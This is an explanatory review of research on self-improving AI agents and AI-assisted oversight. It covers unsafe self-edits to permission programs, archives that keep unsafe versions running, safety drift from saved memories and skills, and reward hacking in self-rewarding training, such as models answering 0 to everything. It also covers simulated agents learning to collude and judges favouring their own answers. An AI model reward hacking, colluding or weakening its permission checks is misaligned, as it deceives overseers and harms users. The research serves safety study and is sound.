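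The methods that used test scores did best on SWE-bench Pro, where they had repeatedly used the same tasks to guide their search. Most of that gain did not carry over to the other two benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by 26.7 points on the Pro tasks but became slightly worse on the other two. ELITE improved on all three benchmarks without ever having received results from them. This is a serious problem for the usual method, because a fixed evaluator can score its own tasks accurately and still reward changes that help on little else.

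The pattern was similar with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, but ELITE had a larger shortfall on the Pro tasks, scoring 45.6% compared with 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It did better on both transfer benchmarks. The evidence is still limited. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE three times with each model, but they ran the competing methods with Qwen only once, and did the same for the version that chooses by score. They also used small subsets of the benchmarks.

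#### What ELITE gives up

ELITE can accept a change that makes it worse, because its scripts check only that a new version runs. Ren and colleagues tested one run afterwards and found that its score had risen from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but had fallen at two of them without the loop detecting it. In the round that led to the first accepted update, one of the seven candidates solved only 3.3% of the tasks, while the others solved between 76.7% and 83.3%. The poor candidate did little damage, since the combined version scored 81.7%, but the system had no measurement that would have revealed its low score.

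Without the validity scripts, average performance across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, about 11 points below the starting agent. But in the run that Ren and colleagues examined, the scripts rejected seven of 48 candidate edits, six of them wrongly, because a check was too strict. The seventh had changed a file outside its permitted area, which is the kind of edit that such a script can catch reliably.

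Dropping the benchmark tests also gives a human reviewer more changes to check. With DeepSeek, the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted a self-modification about every 105 minutes, while ELITE attempted one roughly every four minutes. A full ELITE run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A reviewer could check only the combined versions, which arrive less often, but would then have to understand several changes at once without a test score to help.

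Validity scripts and a programming benchmark might both miss an edit that loosened an agent's permission monitor. A company would have to test the monitor directly, by trying to open forbidden directories, and keep both that test and the decision to accept the edit outside the agent's control.

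## Experiments on whether safety survives repeated self-editing

The benchmarks in those experiments counted completed tasks, so a higher score was no evidence that an agent still respected its permissions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested this directly in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They put small programs through repeated rounds of editing and recorded every action a program took without authorisation.

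An unsafe program can be running because the editor wrote a faulty change, because a safe edit became unsafe when the environment changed, or because the rule for choosing which version runs kept a faulty one in use after tests had exposed the fault. These causes need different remedies. For example, more thorough testing before acceptance helps against faulty edits, but it doesn't help if test results don't affect which version runs.

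### A testbed for permissions

Each program in the testbed handles requests for protected actions and has to work out whether an action is allowed before carrying it out. There are four kinds of task:

- Session authorisation: return a record only while the session has permission to see it.
- Filesystem containment: write a file only inside the authorised folder, even if a link redirects the path elsewhere.
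- Tool approval: run a tool only with a token that covers the tool, the amount, the number of uses and the date.
- User consent: act only if a simulated user has agreed to this particular action and has not withdrawn.

Checking costs ten to twelve times as much as acting, so an editor with instructions to cut costs has an obvious target. Zhang and colleagues call the first program the founder. It is always correct, though half of the founders contain redundant checks. Each round, or generation, then works like this:

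1. A language model reads a parent program, the full permission rules and some test results, and writes two new versions. Its instructions are either to cut costs or to make the code clearer, and in both cases to keep every rule.
2. The incumbent and the two new versions all take the public tests.
3. A fixed ranking rule picks one of the programs that passed, and this becomes the next incumbent.

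The editing models never change, so the experiments cover repeated changes to an agent's parts but not an editor that gets better at editing.

Each test alternates requests with changes, such as a user withdrawing consent. Every starting program has 24 public tests, 24 audit tests that help choose a version for rollback, and 24 hidden tests whose results never reach the editor or the ranking rule. The environment keeps its own record of protected actions, so a program can't hide one by leaving it out of its output. A program counts as safe if it does nothing unauthorised, and as fully correct only if it also completes the permitted work, so refusing every request doesn't count as a repair.

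### A sound edit that becomes unsafe

In one form of the task, a token either has permission or doesn't, and its version number changes whenever its permission does. The founder queries the permission service before every action, and each query uses 12 units. An editor can save most of these units by storing the result and querying again only when the version number has changed. Reading the version number uses 1 unit, as does each action, so the total for ten requests under an unchanged permission falls from 130 units to 32. The edited program passes every test and is correct under these rules.

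Zhang and colleagues then introduced delegated permission, which made a token's permission depend on grants further up a chain. Revoking an upstream grant removes the token's permission but leaves its version number unchanged. The edited program reads the number, finds its stored "yes" and acts without authorisation, whereas the founder queries the service, gets a "no" and stops. In a second variant, a resource could become too sensitive for the token's clearance, again without a change to the token.

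They ran 72 histories, one for each combination of three editors (Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), the two new permission rules and 12 random seeds. After four generations of editing under the complete set of tests, they revealed the new rule and its tests. Of the 24 programs that GPT had edited, 22 were now unsafe. None of the other 48 was unsafe, though most of Sonnet's failed to complete some permitted work. All 72 founders were still fully correct.

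In another set of 66 histories, where the rules stayed the same, GPT's programs were fully correct in all 792 recorded generations, while Qwen's were unsafe at some point in 45 of 66. A stronger optimiser may rely more completely on the current rules, and so lose more when they change.

The tests could not have caught this failure, because the edit broke no rule that existed at the time. A cautious reviewer might still have preferred the founder, which queries the service that actually makes the decision. With ordinary editing and the new tests, the loop had replaced all 22 unsafe programs by the next generation, so the changed environment did little lasting harm on its own. But the loop received the new tests at the same time as the new rule, and a company might not write such tests until after an incident.

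### Old scores that keep an unsafe version running

Recovery was much worse when the system kept an archive and trusted its recorded scores. A search of this kind chooses both which stored program to edit and which one to run. Zhang and colleagues varied the tests behind each choice, using the same 72 histories:

| Tests for the parent | Tests for the running version | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Unsafe on independent tests |
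|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| New | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Old | New | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| New | New | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not. Rechecking only the parent eliminated unsafe parents but did not change which programs ran, because the parent affects only what the editor writes next. In both rows where the running version was chosen using old tests, an unsafe program was running in 132 of 432 recorded generations. When the parent and the running version were both chosen using old scores, a new version that passed the current tests was already available in 123 of those 132 cases. Rechecking the running version eliminated unsafe running programs, as measured by the original tests, even though some parents were unsafe. It required 23% more testing.

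The problem also appeared in existing search software. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code, and with the functions that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parents, update its archive and score agents. Those functions do not refresh scores, which would be harmless on the unchanging benchmarks they were written for. In this experiment, however, the new permission rule took effect after eight edits. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by old scores kept the same unsafe program in use through the hundredth edit. GPT was the editor in all 22, and each of their archives contained a correct alternative.

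In one of these histories, the editor wrote a program with a faulty cache at the third edit. Its recorded score was 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The archive gained correct programs at the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the faulty program's old score was still higher than theirs. When the experimenters rescored every stored program with the current tests, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new.

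Over 60 edits, refreshing reduced the number of unsafe histories from 22 to 0 and raised the number of fully correct ones from 7 to 48. On the independent tests, unsafe histories fell from 25 to 3 and fully correct ones rose from 6 to 43. One of the three remaining failures came from a program that stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, rechecking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated answer for request B look current. None of the original tests put requests in that order.

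On a task built around Casbin, a real permission engine, selection by old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe. These failures occurred with Sonnet as the editor, so the problem is not limited to GPT.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a safety certificate covers only the exact version tested. The permission experiments show that it also covers only the conditions of the test. As a practical response, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording which checks ran against which versions of each component and marking a check as stale when something it depends on changes. That requires someone to know the dependencies, but the editor that stored the permission had no reason to list delegated grants among them.

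Refreshing scores also assumes that the new tests are better than the old ones. If an agent has rewritten the tests, a refresh could replace accurate scores with inflated ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the same frozen programs through the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference that the agent cannot edit. Reviewers could then see which decisions the new tests would change, and whether those changes agree with the reference.

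### What runs when every new version fails

A retention rule can cause harm even when the environment stays the same and the tests detect every fault. Many loops use what Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule:

- If any program passes the tests, run the best of those that passed.
- If none passes, run the incumbent.

ELITE falls back on its incumbent in the same way. This is sensible when the incumbent works, but here the incumbent has just failed the tests too, so the loop runs one of the three programs it correctly rejected.

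To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues collected 42 programs that had become unsafe during ordinary editing and asked GPT and Sonnet to repair each one. All the proposed repairs failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. The keep rule left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the founder made all 14 safe. Both rules had the same proposals and test results, so only the choice of which program to run could explain the difference.

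In a longer experiment with 198 histories, full testing began at the fourth generation. From then on, an unsafe program was running in 346 recorded generations. Each time, it was the previous generation's code, kept after every proposal had failed. Better tests would not have helped, because the tests had already rejected the program. Qwen was the editor in 345 of the 346 cases, and they came from only nine starting points, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise with other models.

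There are several alternatives to keeping the incumbent:

| Rule when nothing passes | What runs next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The incumbent that failed | A known fault stays in service |
| Restore the founder | The first version | The founder may be invalid under new rules |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | Needs stored versions and repeated testing |
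| Pause | Nothing, until a version passes | Permitted work stops |

Rollback is unreliable without the new tests. When the permission rules changed, Zhang and colleagues looked up, for each of the 72 histories, the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Of these versions, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 had other errors, so an operator who restored the "last known good" version would have had a working program only about half the time.

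Validated rollback has to pause when no earlier version is valid. This happened in 24 further histories, where a new rule required a receipt that no existing program handled, including the founder. The editors repaired 23 of the histories in one generation and the last in two, so the keep rule usually ran an unsafe program for one generation, while validated rollback would have paused for one. The practical difference was small, but with a slower editor the keep rule would have left the fault running for longer. In robots, hardware changes can also limit rollback. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that no software rollback can restore behaviour that depended on a gripper someone has replaced.

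### Which version the editor should repair

An editor can work on a different version of a program from the one that runs. Zhang and colleagues gave the 42 failed programs back to the three models that had produced them (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) and compared revising the failed program with revising the founder. The editor had the same tests and the same information about the failures in both cases. After six generations, 14 of the 42 histories were still unsafe when the editor revised the failed program, compared with one when it revised the founder.

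One consent failure suggests why it might matter which program an editor starts from. A user allowed an agent to publish something, then withdrew consent after it had published twice. Two more requests arrived. The faulty program carried out all four because the stored consent still matched the action and had not expired. The repair added one comparison between the state when the user agreed and the current state. An editor that starts from the founder doesn't have to find the missing comparison, since the founder asks the user each time. In this test the faulty program cost 16 units and the repaired one cost 50, because it asked four times instead of once.

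Most of the advantage of editing the founder came from Qwen. Devstral repaired all its programs from either starting point. GPT and Sonnet each received all 42 programs and left at most one unsafe at the end, whichever version they edited. Editing the founder also did not protect anyone during repairs, because the failed incumbent could still be running. Only a fallback rule that restored the founder after a rejection provided that protection. Without the rule, the running program was fully correct in 245 of 252 recorded generations when GPT edited the failed version and in 243 when GPT edited the founder. With the rule, it was fully correct in all 252.

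### What safe rules cost

Zhang and colleagues tested whether safe retention removes the benefit of self-editing, using 288 matched sets of histories, each starting from a correct program (the founder) and running for 12 generations. In the first three rows below, the loop used only half of the public tests for the first three generations, so it accepted many faulty edits. Savings are relative to the founder's running costs.

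| Rule | Unsafe consent programs at the end (of 72) | Fully correct across all tasks (of 288) | Mean saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent and keep it after rejection | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder and keep the incumbent after rejection | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
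| Full tests and validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 42.8% |

Part of the 60.9% came from programs that skipped necessary checks. Among consent programs, 60 of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe coincided with a fall in cost. But 30 of 72 consent programs also ended unsafe when the instructions were to make the code clearer, so pressure to save money was not the only cause. Blocking unauthorised actions kept everything safe, but it did not repair programs that had stopped doing permitted work.

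The savings of about 43% exclude testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next edit, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 35% lower than the founder's under validated rollback and 37% lower with full tests from the start. The redundant checks in half the founders also made savings easier to find. In the experiment with refreshed scores, the median saving was about 17% compared with a program that checks once per request, but 48% compared with a redundant founder.

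These results concern short programs with written permission rules, correct tests and, in most cases, a correct founder to return to. An organisation whose rules are partly unwritten may have none of these. The two-gate rule's guarantee also holds only if future cases resemble the validation data, and a new kind of permission breaks that assumption. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable decline in a more natural setting, where GPT and GLM edited the workflow notes and history handling of customer-service agents. When a customer had withdrawn permission four exchanges earlier, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 42 of 224 cases before the editing and in 40 of 224 after six generations.

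### Drift in weights and memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an agent improves itself at ordinary tasks and nobody checks each update for safety. It compares agents before and after changes to their weights, memory, tools and workflow. The permission rules did not change in these experiments, so the harm came from unsafe updates and from self-improvement loops that kept those updates because they helped with the task.

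To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented their own coding problems and trained on the solutions. Every model became less safe on standard tests, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own problems.

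Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights stay frozen. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so more than half of the requests it stopped refusing did not lead to working harmful code. Instructing the agent to treat the strategies as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

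A longer prompt might make a model less careful whatever the prompt contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

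| Model | Before | With saved experience | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase in harm therefore came mostly from the content of the experience. Notes from completed tasks describe how to proceed and rarely mention when to stop. Harm also increased in all 21 comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made with a fixed memory, across seven models and three benchmarks.

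Some of this increase reflects greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe on household tasks, depending on the model, the agent had been safe only because errors in its output format kept it from finishing the task, and the notes corrected those errors. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

A single event can change an agent's behaviour. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. Each check used only ten test requests, so the timing of the fall is more informative than its exact size.

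In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put an agent's past decisions and rewards into its prompt. A mathematics agent had 0.7 units deducted from its reward for using a coding tool, or 0.2 for reasoning unaided. A correct answer earned 5.0 units on a hard problem and 1.2 on an easy one, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or 42 on an easy one. After up to five easy problems, a model that had been trained to use the tool cut its use on hard problems from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The agent had carried over to hard problems a habit that made sense on easy ones, which is a weaker kind of misalignment than the paper's title suggests.

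Habits can also spread between agents. In another game, eight agents chose whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if at least four took part and by 0.8 if fewer did, while the others kept what they had. In one recorded run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, even though they had been trained not to. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures reduced collusion. In a bargaining game, however, a model trained to keep to its assigned role did so consistently over six rounds, so this kind of drift is not inevitable.

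### Drift in tools, skills and workflows

An agent that saves its own tools may reuse them where they are dangerous. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second could expose a weakness in that tool, for example with an archive that writes files outside its folder. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. This figure doesn't measure change over time, so it shows that the saved tools were often insecure but not that they became worse with reuse.

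In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed saved skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load later, from one task to the next. They cleared everything except the skill library between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from the library. Each of the 25 sequences alternated malicious and harmless tasks and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, for 525 tasks in total.

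The experiments covered 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills. In a new session with no harmful requests, 19 loaded an unsafe skill and 15 caused harm. The saved skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. A team that ranked these methods by usefulness alone would have missed most of the problem.

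When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Their result is therefore mainly about agents that preserve someone else's bad instruction, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that safety declined after harmless experience alone.

On one agent, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completed work also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on harmless examples, reduced harm to 5.3% and lowered completed work only to 52.0%. A control that managed skills by usefulness alone reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completed work to 72.0%, so discarding poor skills may provide much of the benefit.

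Human approval may also help. Lin and colleagues compared two open-source agent systems and found that harmful content persisted in all 40 scenarios where the agent saved its own skills without review, and in none where a person had to approve them. An approval step can therefore hold a skill back, but the comparison didn't measure how often a busy person would notice the harmful part and refuse it.

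*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents whose libraries could hold only 30 skills gradually overwrote older ones that were still useful. If one of the lost skills were a safety check, the storage limit would have the same effect as an edit deleting it.

For workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that rearranges the steps of a coding agent to raise its test scores. After 20 rounds, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow made three independent attempts and selected the best, a design that a reviewer would probably have approved. But the selection step favored detailed answers. When one attempt only simulated an attack and another carried it out in full, it selected the second. Adding an instruction to consider safety to that step reduced successful harmful responses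 only to 77.5%.

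## Experiments in which models help to supervise models

In the AFlow experiment, a model's preference for detailed answers affected only one agent's output. A preference has a much wider effect when a model's grades determine what its successor learns, as with the coding agent that graded ten thousand solutions.

Most training of this kind follows the same loop. A model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a second model or the model in training, and either is much cheaper than a person.

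### Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied them:

1. The model answers prompts that invite harmful replies.
2. It criticises each answer by one of the principles and rewrites it.
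3. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The retrained model writes pairs of answers to more prompts, and a model chooses the answer in each pair that fits a principle better.
5. Engineers train a preference model on those choices and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

People still supplied the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful. For harmlessness, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the principles as a filter on the model's own text. Anyone could read and dispute the principles, but a model made the individual judgments.

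Self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gave the model in training a larger role:

1. People provide a small set of example answers and example gradings.
2. The model writes new prompts and several answers to each.
3. The same model grades those answers.
4. Training makes the best answer to each prompt more likely and the worst less likely.
5. The trained model takes over both the writing and the grading, and the loop repeats.

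Constitutional AI kept the same preference model during reinforcement learning, whereas a self-rewarding model replaces its judge every round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls the self-rewarding loop the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive, because the answers and the grading can both improve, though they can also get worse together.

A judge model's size can affect what it rewards. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own moral arguments. In tests against human ratings, its overall preference agreed most often with its judgment of the rhetoric, while a 31-billion-parameter judge's preference agreed most often with its judgment of the logic. A small model trained on its own verdicts might therefore learn to sound persuasive before it learns to argue well.

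### How long the gains last

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can hide the answer key during training and use it afterwards to test the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common answer. At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it did as well as training on the true answers.

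On the third set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions, in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received full reward both times because all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

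He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why rewarding agreement leads to this. RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and "unsupervised" means that the model does not receive the answers. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, the odds of the majority answer would change by

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

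β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose the multiplier is 3, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. The odds of the wrong answer then go from 2:3 to 2:1, 6:1 and 18:1. After three rounds the model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 3% of the time. If the right answer had started with 40%, the same process would have made the model almost always correct. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

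When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems separately, using its own confidence as the reward, on only three did training change whether the model's most likely answer was correct. On the other 22, the model only became more certain. They also tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting they tried. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

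Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse. With 128 problems or fewer, performance stayed stable for the 600 steps of the experiment, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one run, the model's majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, yet its scores on separate competitions improved. Greater confidence evidently helped on problems where the model had already leaned towards the right answer. Brief training on a small set is therefore fairly safe, but these results do not support running the loop indefinitely.

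A loop can also stall when it has the right answers, so a bad judge is only one possible reason for a plateau. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested two older methods that keep a model's solutions only if the final answer is correct. Over five rounds on medical questions, both improved and then declined, possibly because they collected too many easy examples. A newer method that gathered more hard examples kept improving, though by less each time. In *EvoCoT* (2025), one model's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 over two rounds and slipped to 52.9 in the third.

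Other designs have lasted longer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes across different wordings of a question, which kept voting accuracy stable where ordinary majority voting collapsed. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge trains alongside the model that solves problems, and the judge's accuracy on a separate judging test rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge whose stated confidence has been matched to how often it is right. Over 25,600 answers from a changing model, the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy.

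Self-rewarding also has some theoretical support. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds. They attribute this to the model becoming more internally stable and consistent. But a model that answers 0 to every question is also perfectly consistent, so the practical value of the result depends on whether consistent answers tend to be correct on the task. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

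The study by He and colleagues did not cover general self-rewarding models. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a closer case, in which a model reads its own answers and accepts or rejects each one. Training favoured the accepted answers, and Zhou kept a hidden answer key for auditing. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94% after training, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

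The gap between the two figures is

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low by limiting how much the model could reason. When a similar model wrote out its reasoning and got 84% of the answers right, the measured gap was about 9 percentage points out of a possible 16. The danger is greatest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where people most need a reliable judge.

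### Why people would use AI to build oversight

Despite these failures, the practical case for AI help is strong, because people can't review everything that AI systems produce. If a team of agents makes 1,000 changes a day and a careful reviewer can examine 20, the company needs 50 reviewers, and twice as many when the agents double their output. AI review is imperfect, but without it many changes would realistically get no review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if Claude generates code faster than people can check it, and it already uses Claude to review proposed changes.

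Some work may also be too difficult for an unaided person to judge. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for this problem in 2018. Suppose people want to train an agent to design computer chips but can't tell a good design from a bad one. They first train simpler assistants to estimate a chip's heat output, measure its speed and look for security flaws. People can evaluate each of those narrower tasks, and with the assistants' help they can evaluate the chip-designing agent. That agent might later help them evaluate something even harder.

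In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith applies the argument to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He considers AI labour especially important there because AI may advance too quickly for human researchers to do the work themselves in time. He favours starting with experimental research, where people can check results more easily, and using the progress to help with conceptual problems.

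This argument doesn't require people to trust every AI verdict. If an assistant reports a flaw in a permission monitor, it can supply a request that the monitor wrongly allows, and an engineer can run that request in a minute. A report that there are no flaws is much harder to check. AI help is therefore easier to justify when it directs people to evidence than when its approval replaces their own.

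### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue against relying on such help in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They assume that the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. They warn that a company could still be convinced by a mistaken safety assessment and deploy an unsafe system.

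Training on human approval can make a model's remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90. Training against their objections could remove most of those 90 and leave the 10 they miss. The work would contain fewer errors, but reviewers would catch almost none of them. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested.

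Shared errors also make it harder to combine evidence. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and would all pass the model if it were false, that chance is at least one in 20. Models that share weights, data and training are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that recursive reward modelling is enough, since it lacks a good way to combine the assistants' correlated findings.

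Research on model judges has found a measurable version of this problem, but it is easy to overstate because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may write good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgements of their quality.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tests that a program could check, so they knew when a judge was wrong. On programming problems, most of the 12 judges were more likely to pass a failing answer if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing answers as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge could have the same ratio with low error rates, for example by wrongly passing 0.5% of other models'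 failing answers and 10% of its own.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded partly on qualities such as tone, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Some judges showed none, and two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) had also found self-preference in several GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in weaker Claude models.

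A judge may also favour answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families compare one another's answers, with no model judging its own. The usual calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gave Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi roughly none. But answer quality also affects that calculation, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, Gemma 8.4 and Llama 3.4.

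Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' bias toward text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Answer order was a larger source of error, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. Still, the average family bias of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one public leaderboard. A company using such a judge to compare two training methods could easily pick the one whose output sounded more like the judge's own.

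### Different judges, easier checks and human samples

An obvious remedy is to use judges from different companies. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. Zhou's experiment put the idea under more pressure, because training had already produced answers that appealed to one judge. The table shows the share of the wrong answers that each judge accepted:

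| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Only the Qwen3-4B judge had taken part in the training, yet every other judge became more lenient too. The panel accepted 581 wrong answers, and would still have accepted about 497 if the three judges had kept their individual acceptance rates but made independent mistakes. Most of the failure therefore came from answers becoming more convincing to each judge separately, and a smaller part from the judges being fooled by the same answers. Training directly against the panel did not solve the problem. The result resembles the programming experiment in which most of 30 agents failed on the same problems, but here the judges came from different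 companies.

The other common reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. This is true of Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, because anyone can check a solution with a little arithmetic. In one study, He and colleagues trained models on their own verdicts about Countdown solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 of training, as the model found answers that its checker wrongly accepted, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. A model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

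School mathematics is easy to check, so Zhou's judges had the same advantage in principle, but they didn't use it. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of them. Using this stricter judge as the reward also prevented the problem from developing during training.

Committing to an answer first works because the judge could solve about 93% of those problems. A judge that does this accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how many it can accept. If it could solve only 30% of the problems, that limit would be 70%, and it would also reject many correct answers. Committing first therefore makes a capable judge more careful but does much less for a supervisor weaker than the system it reviews.

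Human checks can be effective even when people see only a small fraction of the work. In Zhou's experiment, a person who marked 50 random answers would have found about 10 correct, whereas the judge's acceptance rate implied 47. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. But a small random sample will usually miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 50 will include no dangerous answers about 95% of the time.

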